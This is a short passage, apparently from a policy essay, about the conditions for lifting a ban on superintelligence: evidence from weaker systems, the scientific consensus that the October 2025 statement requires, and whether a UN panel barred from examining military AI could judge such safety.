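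Researchers can test self-improvement in a small model, but there is no small version of superintelligence to test. Any evidence for lifting the ban would have to come from weaker systems and from theory.

The October 2025 statement makes lifting the ban depend partly on agreement among scientists that superintelligence is safe. States could ask the UN panel to report on whether scientists agree, since it already looks for broad scientific consensus. States would still have to decide how much disagreement to accept, and whether a panel that is not allowed to examine military AI could judge the safety of a system that armed forces would want to use.
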